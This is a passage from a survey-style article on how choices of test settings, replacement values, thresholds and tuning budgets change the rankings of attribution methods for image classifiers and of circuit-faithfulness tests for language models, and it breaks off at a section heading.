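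Picard and colleagues also ran the test on a ResNet50 and a vision transformer with up to 11 kinds of replacement, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. On both networks, the ranking of methods changed considerably from one kind of replacement to another.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, found the same problem. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were consistently the two best methods in the deletion test, but the replacement strategy determined which came first. The paper concludes that the most principled strategy is attention masking, in which the transformer ignores the removed patches. This avoids the need for a replacement value, but it works only on networks with attention.

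### Insertion and a custom replacement image

The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting from an image made entirely of replacement values and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. On ResNet50, Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave much steadier rankings than deletion.

They argue that this stability is misleading. To measure how unusual an image is for the network, they compared the inner activations it produced with those of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images very unusual by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. A method may therefore do well on insertion because it quickly makes a strange image look normal, rather than because it finds the pixels that mattered in the original photograph.

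In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get more consistent rankings. Picard and colleagues tried this with a wider range of replacements and found it no more stable than the separate tests. The combination is still used as the main faithfulness score in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), though that paper also measures how the scores change with the choice of perturbation.

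According to Picard and colleagues, a good replacement should remove information without producing images unlike the training data. None of the usual replacements did both. ResNet50 assigned a high probability to some class for most images made entirely of replacement values. Filling the gap with a generative model can restore the information the test is meant to remove. If VGG16 recognises a retriever by the lawn, a deletion test should remove the lawn first, but the generator would probably put it back. Picard and colleagues show this with a husky that a network recognises by the snow.

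They propose creating a special image for each network, one that leaves the inputs of its last layer as close to zero as possible:

φ* = arg min ‖h(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))‖²

The function h is the network without its last layer. An image consists of waves of different frequencies, and r holds their average strengths in the dataset. The search changes only the phases φ, which determine where the waves line up, and F⁻¹ turns the strengths and phases into pixels. Only the last layer's biases then influence the class scores.

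This image gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. That is partly by construction, because Picard and colleagues measure both properties from the network's activations or class scores, and the search pushes the activations towards zero. They don't show that using the image makes rankings steadier or more accurate. The search may also miss the best image. The nine networks they tried produced very different images, so two networks would face different tests. The new image would be better justified than black or grey, but it wouldn't be neutral, because on a linear model it would still favour Integrated Gradients when that method uses the same image as its reference.

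### Thresholds in localization tests

Localization tests have fewer settings, but even one setting can change the ranking. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, studied a test that keeps only the pixels above a threshold and compares them with the region where people expect the evidence. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

Aksoy applied seven methods to a network that detects melanoma, rescaled the values in each resulting map to between 0 and 1, and scored the maps for 500 skin images against outlines of the lesions. XRAI, which scored best overall, builds on Integrated Gradients but assigns importance to whole regions. The table leaves out two variants of Integrated Gradients that scored between the plain and the smoothed version.

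| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME moves from fourth place to first as the threshold rises, because its score stays the same while the others fall. Its maps probably held only two values, so every threshold selected the same pixels. But when a map has a few extreme pixels, rescaling its maximum to 1 leaves the rest close to 0, so a high threshold keeps almost no pixels.

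Aksoy writes that the threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points", but this number compares one method's score at a single threshold with its area over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure a change in ranking. Plain Integrated Gradients has the largest difference, yet it comes last at every threshold in the table. The comparison is also slightly off because the thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.95, so the area covers only 0.9 of the scale. This is why LIME's area is 10% below its score, which is the same at every threshold.

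Aksoy recommends using the area under the curve, which avoids having to choose a single threshold. But it gives equal weight to thresholds nobody would use, and the result still depends on how the researcher rescales the maps. The evidence comes from one network and one dataset. Keeping a fixed share of pixels from each map, as Anani and colleagues did, would at least prevent a few extreme values from determining how many pixels count.

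### Many methods, many tests

One possible remedy is to use more tests. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tried this on a large scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, includes 17 methods and 20 tests and covers photographs, medical volumes and 3D point clouds. It contains 7,560 combinations across all datasets and networks.

The tests often disagreed, even when they were meant to measure the same property. On images, the 11 faithfulness tests ranked occlusion anywhere from 2nd to 16th. Pixel flipping, which removes individual pixels, ranked it 16th, while region perturbation, which removes patches, ranked it 3rd. Occlusion also works by covering patches, which may explain part of the difference. LRP came first on a test of sufficiency, which measures whether the highest-scoring pixels are enough to preserve the output, but 11th or lower on every other faithfulness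 test.

Klein and colleagues checked whether each method's ranks varied significantly less across tests than random ranks would. For occlusion, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they did in only about 27% of cases. A researcher could therefore make these methods look good or bad by choosing which one or two tests to report. KernelSHAP's ranks were much more consistent across tests, but mainly because they were consistently poor on images.

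Agreement between tests doesn't guarantee that they are reliable either. The three complexity tests agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because the tests treat every pixel separately. A map of scattered single pixels therefore counts as simpler than a smooth patch from Grad-CAM, even though most people would find the patch easier to read.

Klein and colleagues take the median score for each combination of dataset and network, average these medians, and rank the methods separately for each test. They then report the mean and median of each method's ranks, along with their spread, which shows how much the tests disagree. By this standard, the best method overall was Expected Gradients, which works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many sampled references. Klein and colleagues say it was consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness.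 This fits their results on images, but on point clouds its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, compared with 5.2 for LIME. Expected Gradients also came last on all three complexity tests on images.

An average over tests depends on which tests someone chooses to include, just as an average over settings of one test depends on the choice of settings. Several of the 11 faithfulness tests are variants of the deletion test, so anything that favours a method in one of them may count several times. Some of the data also look wrong. For medical volumes, three of the faithfulness tests rank all 17 methods in the same order, which is largely the order used in the table. This suggests tied or missing scores rather than real agreement.

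### Retraining the network after removal

A deletion test gives the network images with holes in them, unlike the images it was trained on. Its output may fall because important evidence is gone or because the image looks strange. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to separate these causes. The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the explanation must have missed useful pixels. Many popular methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

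Cai and colleagues think the test was at fault because it leaves pixels with negative credit in place. For example, long fur in a photograph of a retriever might get negative credit because it points more strongly to a spaniel. ROAR removes the fur from spaniel photographs, where its credit is positive, but leaves it in retriever photographs. A network trained on these images can then use long fur to recognise retrievers, and its high accuracy makes a correct explanation look bad.

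To solve this, they keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest, so that high accuracy becomes a good sign. In a second test, they remove the pixels with the largest credits regardless of sign, so low accuracy is good. To save time, they fine-tune only the classification head of the existing network, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, which is 100 times faster than full retraining. This also keeps the test closer to the original model, since a fully retrained network could learn to use evidence that the original ignored. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves on ImageNet, and a larger area is better.

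| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Input times gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with smoothing | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The main problem is that Cai and colleagues validate the new tests by checking whether they rank the methods in the order they expect from theory: Integrated Gradients first, then SmoothGrad, then the plain gradient. This is circular if the tests are supposed to show which method is best. They also replace the removed pixels with the reference value of Integrated Gradients, arguing that any other value would separate the test from the question the method answers. That argument is reasonable for testing Integrated Gradients alone, but in a ranking, this choice may give it an advantage over the plain gradient and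 SmoothGrad, which have no reference value.

On SwinT, a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients did much worse than SmoothGrad and little better than chance. Cai and colleagues blame the method this time, and suggest that credits cancel out along its straight path. Their example is (x₁ − x₂)², for which Integrated Gradients gives neither feature any credit at (1, 1) when the reference is (0, 0). They say averaging over several paths would help, but it can't in this example. The output is zero at both points, so the credits must add up to zero. The two features also play identical roles, so a method that treats them alike must give both zero. The explanation for SwinT may still be right, but if ROAR had produced the same ranking, it would have been treated as evidence against ROAR.

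### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also build a network by hand, so that they know how it works before any method explains it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) offer a collection of such networks, each designed to isolate one kind of behaviour, along with ordinary trained networks for the same tasks. In the conflict task, one feature can cancel the effect of another, just as a normal temperature means little if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. In the interaction task, a category changes the weight of a numerical feature. In the zero-value task, a value of zero is important, as it is for heart rate. The table shows the average squared error for four of the methods they tested.

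| Method | Conflict, built → trained | Interaction, built → trained | Zero value, built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.175 → 0.108 | 0.000 → 0.124 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 → 0.060 | 0.000 → 0.084 | 0.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 → 0.068 | 0.073 → 0.074 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 → 0.574 | 0.128 → 0.131 | 0.000 |

No method is best at everything. On the hand-built networks, sampled Shapley values handle conflicts better than Integrated Gradients but handle interactions worse. Both results reverse on the trained networks, but the differences are small compared with the variation between trials. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

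The correct answers also depend on a convention for dividing credit, because Lee and colleagues derived them by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. Suppose a numerical feature has a weight of 3 when the category is 1 and a weight of 1 when it is 0. For a value of 2 and a category of 1, the output is 6. Input times gradient gives the numerical feature 2 · 3 = 6. The Shapley value, measured from zero, gives it 4 and the category 2. Input times gradient had no error on the hand-built interaction network, so 6 must be the benchmark's correct answer. Someone who thinks the category deserves part of the credit could reject that answer without misunderstanding the network.

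Known-answer tests are more convincing when they check a requirement that holds under every reasonable convention, for instance that a feature with no influence gets no credit. DiFull checks this for disconnected images. One of the networks in XAI-Units has features that raise all class scores equally, so they don't affect the probabilities after the softmax. DeepLIFT gave these features a lot of credit, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to the popular software library Captum, which applied a normalization step to the wrong output. When they applied the step to the class scores, as DeepLIFT's designers had recommended, the error fell to zero.

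## Should each method run on common settings or on its own best settings?

The DeepLIFT error that Lee and colleagues traced to Captum was a bug. But even when the code is correct, the default settings in libraries like Captum can suit one network and fail on another. A researcher comparing methods must either accept the defaults or search for better settings, and this choice can change which method performs best.

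### How sensitive explanations are to settings

In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen measured the effect of changing one setting of a method while keeping the others fixed. They studied seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, trained to ignore small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. They scored the maps with localization, deletion and insertion tests.

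Occlusion is the simplest example. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background and varied the size of the patch that covers part of the image. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 29 pixels or less gave blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted a region bigger than the ball. The right patch size therefore depends on the size of the object, which varies from photograph to photograph. When the patch width changed by only one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, the maps looked almost the same, but on the two ordinary networks the localization scores varied by about 10% of their mean.

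Some settings matter more to a person reading one map than to a researcher ranking methods. For example, LIME chooses segments at random, so its map for a photograph changes with the random seed. Over 1,735 photographs these changes mostly cancel out, and the average score hardly moves. Changing the number of segments made LIME's average insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. The ratio is large partly because the seed has so little effect on the average, but it does show that the number of segments is the setting that could alter a ranking.

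The effect of a setting can also depend on the network. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area to blur in an image that removes the evidence for a class. When Bansal and colleagues increased its blur radius, the maps became noisier and sparser for ResNet-50 but smoother and more concentrated for the robust version of that network. A radius that makes the method look good on one network may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

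Networks don't have to differ this much to need different settings. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles. For each task, they used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, explained each case ten times with LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, and checked how many samples each network needed before the ten explanations stabilized.

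Captum's default for LIME was 50 samples. By the study's count, this was enough for 96 of 99 networks that classified beans, 65 of 100 that classified breast tumours, 34 of 51 that classified radar signals and only 1 of 20 that classified news. The study concludes that users need to tune explanation methods for each model separately.

The exact counts are doubtful. Under the stated rule, a network counts as stable once the next larger number of samples improves stability by less than a factor of two. On the tumour data, going from 25 to 50 samples improved LIME's average stability by a factor of about 1.5, so most networks should have counted as stable at 25 samples, but the table lists none.

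With Captum's default of 25 samples, repeated KernelSHAP explanations of the same tumour were on average about 83,000 units apart, compared with 0.45 at 50 samples. This is probably because KernelSHAP fits one coefficient for each of the 30 features, and 25 samples are too few to determine them. A comparison that used the default would have tested the sample size more than the method.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. They trained networks to detect two defects in barley kernels, a fungal infection called pink fusarium and missing skin. LIME's explanation of a single kernel changed when they divided the image into different segments. They also ran three versions of LRP, each with different rules for the layers, and ranked 14 explanations by combining many tests. On kernels with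 missing skin, the three versions of LRP came 1st, 4th and 13th. Someone who had tried only the version ranked 13th would have concluded that LRP was almost the worst choice for barley, when another version was the best.

### Settings that converge and settings that don't

Some settings, such as the number of steps in Integrated Gradients or the number of samples in KernelSHAP, only control how closely the software approximates a quantity that the method already defines. Treating these settings fairly takes only computing time, because a researcher can increase them until the map stops changing, without looking at a scoring test.

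Changing Occlusion's patch width or LIME's segments doesn't bring the result closer to any such limit. With a patch 17 pixels wide, Occlusion measures the effect of hiding a smaller part of the photograph than it does with a patch 53 pixels wide. Sometimes the application gives a reason to choose one value. Tětková and colleagues tried many ways of segmenting the barley images and picked one that consistently divided the kernel into several smaller pieces and kept the whole background as one segment. That choice didn't require a score either, though another team might have preferred larger pieces.

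Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. As Bansal and colleagues averaged more noisy copies in SmoothGrad, its maps for ResNet-50 became cleaner, but they also became more similar to the plain gradient maps for the robust version, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on a standard measure of image similarity. The robust version is a different model, with an accuracy of 56% compared with 76% for the original, so the extra samples made ResNet-50's maps harder to tell apart from another network's.

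Disputes about fair tuning mainly concern the settings that neither converge nor follow from the application.

### Five rules and one example

There are at least five ways to handle such settings in a comparison:

- Published defaults: every method runs with the settings its designers or its software recommend.
- Best setting: every method runs with the setting that gives it the highest score.
- Equal trials: every method gets the same number of randomly chosen settings and keeps the best one.
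- Average: every method receives its mean score over all permitted settings.
- Worst case: every method receives its lowest score.

Suppose methods A and B each have three settings, and higher scores are better. Method A scores 0.50 with its default setting and 0.52 and 0.54 with the other two. Method B scores 0.40 with its default setting and 0.45 and 0.70 with the other two.

| Rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
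|---|---|---|---|
| Published defaults | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Best setting | 0.54 | 0.70 | B |
| Equal trials, one each | 0.520 | 0.517 | A |
| Equal trials, two each | 0.533 | 0.617 | B |
| Average | 0.520 | 0.517 | A |
| Worst case | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |

With one random trial, a method's expected score is its average. With two trials of different settings, method A's possible pairs of scores are 0.50 and 0.52, 0.50 and 0.54, and 0.52 and 0.54. Only the better score in each pair counts, so A's expected score is (0.52 + 0.54 + 0.54)/3 = 0.533. Method B's is (0.45 + 0.70 + 0.70)/3 = 0.617. The extra trial changes the winner because B's one excellent setting is now included in two out of three cases instead of one out of three.

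All these results are correct, and they matter to different people. Someone who will use the software unchanged should look at the defaults and choose A, while someone with time to tune and a reliable way to recognise a good setting should choose B. The worst case would interest a user who can't check the settings, for instance because another company supplies the explanations.

Each rule also has a weakness. Defaults reward designers who tuned them on the same kind of data used in the comparison, usually ImageNet photographs. Tětková and colleagues report that published settings don't work on images that look very different. The average, like an average over test settings, depends on which settings someone chooses to include. If method B's researcher leaves out the setting that scores 0.45, B's average rises to 0.55 and B wins. The worst case is even more sensitive to this choice, because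 adding one absurd setting can ruin a method's score.

The plain gradient has almost no settings, so it gets the same score under every rule for choosing settings. Its rank can still change with the other methods' scores. It will tend to rank higher when those methods are scored at their worst settings and lower when they are scored at their best.

### Equal budgets

Researchers who study the automatic tuning of algorithms have dealt with this question for longer. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) collects advice from COSEAL, an international network of these researchers. It recommends giving all methods the same tuning budget and treating older methods with the same care as the new one. The range of settings to search should include the existing defaults and be wide enough to contain the best values. Any difference in how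 each method's settings are searched needs a good reason. The paper also recommends measuring the final results on separate problems not used for tuning.

The advice addresses a common bias. A team that introduces a method usually spends months adjusting it, and may then run rival methods once with default settings. In the example, a team that tuned B fully and left A on its default settings would report that B wins by 0.70 to 0.50, but 0.04 of that lead comes only from not tuning A. If A's team did the same in reverse, it would report that A wins by 0.54 to 0.40.

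But an equal budget can mean an equal number of trials or equal computing time, and the two can differ greatly. In *Playing the Network Backward*, one map on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 took 0.08 seconds with LRP's γ-rule, 1.12 seconds with SmoothGrad and 6.71 seconds with KernelSHAP. Thirty trials on 50 photographs would take about 2 minutes for LRP, 28 minutes for SmoothGrad and 2.8 hours for KernelSHAP. Equal computing time would allow more than 80 LRP trials for each KernelSHAP trial.

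Comparing methods after equal time rather than an equal number of trials can reverse a result. If a run of method B takes twice as long as a run of method A, B completes one trial in the time A completes two. A then leads by 0.533 to 0.517, although B would lead with two trials each. Eimer and colleagues note that even "time" has several meanings, such as clock time, processor time or the number of arithmetic operations, and that the right one depends on the purpose of the study. They also mention proposals to include the resources spent on tuning in an algorithm's total, which few researchers do.

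Methods also differ in how many settings they have. Thirty trials would cover every sensible patch width for occlusion but only about 1% of the 2,592 LRP configurations that Pahde and colleagues searched. This is less unfair than it looks, because if each trial picks a configuration at random, the chance that at least one of 30 lands in the best 5% is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, however long the list is. But if a long list is full of useless combinations, even its best 5% may not all be good, as they might be in a carefully chosen list. An equal number of trials therefore gives the methods an equal chance only if somebody has drawn up their lists with similar care.

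Equal budgets are still the best of the five rules for researchers who want to know how good a method can be with reasonable effort. Reporting scores for several budgets, including the default settings with no search, would show whether the best-scoring method changes as effort increases.

### Tuning on the test that ranks

Giving methods equal tuning budgets doesn't settle what they should be tuned to achieve. When researchers have no correct explanations to aim for, they usually tune a method on a scoring test and then rank it with the same test. Automatic tuning is possible in practice, but it produces explanations that are good according to the chosen test. Tětková and colleagues go further and say that automatic tuning isn't possible for explanations, because no single measure captures how good an explanation is overall.

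Tuning on one set of photographs and ranking on another prevents a method from winning because its settings happen to fit a few photographs, but the settings can still fit a peculiarity of the test. References that match the deletion test's replacement value score better on it, at least on a linear model. A search over references for Integrated Gradients would therefore select black if the test paints pixels black and grey if it paints them grey. Either choice would also score better on new photographs, because the advantage applies to all of them. The retriever team, which allows tuning only on photographs kept out of the final test, would not detect this.

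Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *BEE*, make tuning to the test an explicit part of an explanation method. BEE, short for Baseline Exploration-Exploitation, builds on Integrated Gradients. Its designers argue that nobody has agreed on the best reference or the best scoring test, so a method should adapt the reference to whichever test matters to the user. For each test, it works as follows:

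1. On 5,000 training images, BEE tries five types of reference, scores the resulting maps with the test and learns which types tend to do well for which images.
2. For a new image, it draws eight references, favouring the promising types, and computes a map from each.
3. It scores the eight maps with the test and returns the best one.

An optional version keeps learning while it explains the new image. Barkan and colleagues counted how often each type of reference gave the best map on a ResNet101. The results differed greatly between insertion and deletion, although both aim to measure faithfulness.

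| Type of reference | Wins on insertion | Wins on deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise around the original | 41% | 19% |
| Uniform random noise | 26% | 51% |
| Constant value | 13% | 4% |
| Training examples | 11% | 2% |
| Blurred original | 9% | 24% |

BEE beat all its rivals on all eight tests. On deletion, where lower is better, the standard version scored 11.19 on ResNet101, compared with 13.18 for the best rival and 13.49 for Integrated Gradients. But the rivals ran with the settings their designers recommended, while BEE had learned from each test and could then choose among eight maps for every image. If the scores of the eight maps were random draws from a normal distribution, the best would be about 1.4 standard deviations better than the average, even if no type of reference was better than another. BEE also worked at the network's last convolutional layer, so part of its lead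 over Integrated Gradients may come from the difference in depth.

Barkan and colleagues could reply that choosing the best map is part of the method. Unlike a classifier that is given the correct labels, BEE uses only information available in practice, because anyone can run a deletion test on a new photograph. They also found that BEE's procedure improved other methods of the same family, which is a good reason to apply it to the competing methods in the main comparison too.

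The reply also has the awkward consequence that a user who asks why the network classified a photograph as a retriever could get one map if the deletion test will score it and another if the insertion test will, even though the network, photograph and question are the same. At most, BEE's high scores show that it is good at finding maps that score well on a given test. They can't establish that those maps are more faithful, because that depends on whether the test measures faithfulness.

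*Playing the Network Backward* is more careful. It searched 2,021 configurations across all methods that have settings, using 50 photographs, and reports final scores on 565 others. For each method, it selects one configuration using three localization tests and a separate one using three faithfulness tests. The paper's own method, the Routing Game, treats the backward pass through the network as a game between two players. Without tuning, it is equivalent to LRP's α2β1-rule. The table shows results on ViT-B/16, and the rivals that have settings are also tuned for localization. Pixel flipping is a deletion test that stops after 20% of the pixels, and sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the photograph changes slightly.

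| Configuration | Localization (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game, untuned | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |

Tuning moved the Routing Game from near the bottom to the top for localization. Untuned, it beat only the plain gradient among the seven rivals in the paper's main comparison. But the tuned version was less faithful and much less robust than the untuned one, so whether tuning seems to have helped depends on which measure is reported. Tuning for faithfulness instead improved its pixel-flipping score to 6.78, which was still worse than AttnLRP's.

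The main table gives all the scores for the same configuration, so readers can see the trade-off between localization and faithfulness. Combining the localization score of one configuration with the faithfulness score of the other would have described a method that nobody can run.

On a second dataset, Pascal VOC, the Routing Game kept its old settings while every rival's settings were searched again, and it still led for localization by 0.459 to 0.413. This is strong evidence that its settings weren't overfitted to the original photographs, especially since the comparison favoured the rivals. But the localization test was of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that the maps reflect the network's reasoning any better. The LRP rules remained more faithful on this dataset too.

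### Would tuning on the test change the ranking anyway?

Machine learning textbooks forbid tuning a classifier on the data used to measure its accuracy. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, checked how much harm this does. They used eight types of network on each of five benchmarks, two for images and three for language. For each type on each benchmark, they made 30 runs, each with a fresh split of the data and 30 randomly chosen configurations, which required 36,000 trained models in total. In each run, they compared the test accuracy of the configuration that was most accurate on separate validation data with that of the configuration that was most accurate on the test data.

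Tuning on the test data raised accuracy slightly on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points. In 48% of the runs there was no gain, nearly always because both selections gave the same configuration. The best network was the same on every benchmark, and the full rankings were identical on three. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbouring networks changed places, but the differences between them were well within the normal variation from run to run.

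This suggests that ranking methods on the images used for tuning may be fairly harmless, as long as every method is treated the same way. Fregonara and colleagues warn that a network tuned on the test data has an advantage over one tuned on validation data. In their results on MRPC, a benchmark for recognising paraphrases, the language model DeBERTa led RoBERTa by 86.23% to 85.96% when both were tuned on validation data. RoBERTa reached 87.13% when tuned on the test data, so it would have come first if it alone had been tuned that way. BEE's comparison had a similar imbalance, because only BEE adapted to the tests.

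The main reason to doubt that rankings of explanation methods would be as stable, even with equal treatment, is that the study changed only the data. Validation and test accuracy both measure the share of correct labels, so a configuration that does well on one usually does well on the other. Two tests of explanations may reward different things, as the Routing Game's results show. We can therefore learn from the study about tuning and ranking on the same photographs, but little about doing both with the same flawed test.

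The gains were also similar for all networks on a benchmark, so their ranking did not change. The networks shared the same few kinds of settings, such as the learning rate, whereas explanation methods do not. In the experiments on ViT-B/16, tuning raised the Routing Game's localization score by 0.202 but could not raise the plain gradient's.

Fregonara and colleagues used random search with a small budget and chose one configuration for the whole test set. They caution that methods that learn from earlier trials could overfit more. BEE learns from earlier trials and also chooses a separate map for each image, so it has far more freedom to adapt.

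A closer equivalent for explanations would be to tune every method on one faithfulness test and rank them all on another that uses a different replacement value. *Playing the Network Backward* partly does this by reporting faithfulness for the configurations tuned for localization. The Routing Game had the best localization scores on all three networks, leading by 0.685 to 0.613 on VGG-16 and 0.719 to 0.711 on ResNet-50. But a version of LRP did better at pixel flipping on all three.

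## Does the problem return when the internals of language models are explained?

The methods compared so far score a model's inputs. AttnLRP, for example, gives each token of a prompt a share of a language model's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens between the prompt and the output. Their methods also need adjustments, and so do the tests that rank those methods.

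### Circuits and feature directions

A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. A circuit is a set of these components, or of connections between them, that supposedly carries out one task. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit that does this in GPT-2, an early language model.

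Other researchers look for concepts instead of tasks. At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A feature direction is a direction in the space of these vectors that stands for a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone with labelled texts can find this direction by averaging the vectors for texts about the bridge and subtracting the average for other texts.

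A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It turns a layer's vector x into a much longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₀ counts the features in use and λ is the penalty for each one. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find, so somebody has to name its features afterwards. Usually another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a short description.

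### An ablation test, step by step

To check a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model and see whether the task still works. For IOI, a typical test runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt about John and Mary, and record the logit difference, which is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John".
2. Run it on a similar prompt with three unrelated names, and store what every component computes.
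3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite everything outside the circuit with the stored values.
4. Divide the new logit difference by the original one. The result is the circuit's faithfulness on this prompt.
5. Repeat for many prompts and average.

Suppose the circuit adds 3 to the logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 4. On the prompt with unrelated names, the rest of the model adds −1, so the test leaves a difference of 2 and the circuit scores 50%. A researcher could also replace the rest of the model's contribution with zero, which leaves 3 and gives a score of 75%. Replacing it with its average over many prompts gives 80% if that average is 0.2. When the rest of the model lowers the logit difference, removing its contribution can push the score above 100%.

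This is the same problem as choosing a replacement value in the image tests. Values from another prompt have an advantage over black pixels because each component produces them on some input. However, the model may never produce the mixture of values from two prompts by itself.

The researcher must also decide whether to overwrite components (nodes) or the connections between them (edges). Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of them receives.

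### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared the tests in seven published studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the test for the IOI circuit. The original test overwrote nodes with averages only at token positions outside the circuit, and the circuit scored 87%.

Overwriting edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% at specific positions. This worried Miller and colleagues because Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its edges and positions, which makes this version the most direct test of their claim. Overwriting with values from another prompt gave lower scores than overwriting with averages, though for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant. Overwriting at every token position instead of specific ones also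 lowered the score, and some combinations gave results below 0%. Scores were higher when the prompt named the giver first, as in the example about John and Mary.

The order of averaging and calculating percentages can also change the result. Suppose two prompts have original logit differences of 4 and 1, and both become 2 in the test. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Calculating the percentages first gave the IOI circuit a much higher score, and on a few prompts it scored tens of thousands of percent.

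A second circuit, which recalls a famous athlete's sport, shows that replacing values inside a model can add information as well as remove it. There are three possible sports, so a model with no relevant information should be right about 33% of the time. Miller and colleagues found roughly that accuracy when they overwrote the whole model with average values. When they used values from another prompt instead, accuracy fell to 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

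### The replacement defines the task

Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit should not be in doubt. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, and by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing the values with zeros removes the position information and breaks the program, so by this second test the connection is part of the circuit.

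An earlier study counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and used that circuit to judge three circuit-finding algorithms, which worked with values from other prompts. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead scored the algorithms against the circuit that is correct for those values, all three were perfect.

Both circuits are correct, but they answer different questions. For IOI, replacing activations with zeros tests whether the circuit both predicts that a name comes next and identifies which name, while replacing them with averages over similar prompts tests only the second step. Reference inputs for images raise the same difficulty, though with language models the researcher can often say in plain words what each replacement leaves out.

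Two years later, researchers still use different tests. *MechRL* (2026) runs the original prompt and overwrites the edges outside the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does the reverse, running the altered prompt and inserting original values into the circuit's edges. Miller and colleagues had pointed out that inserting original values lets information escape through connections outside the circuit. The animacy study also averages the scores of individual prompt pairs and accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, so averaging in a different order could produce a different circuit.

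*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs several kinds of replacement and reports the result of each. This is more informative than a single number, but researchers still have to decide what to do when the results disagree. They also have to choose the prompts, which can change the score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an IOI circuit found on prompts with one order of names scored −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the other.

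### MIB: the same test for every circuit finder

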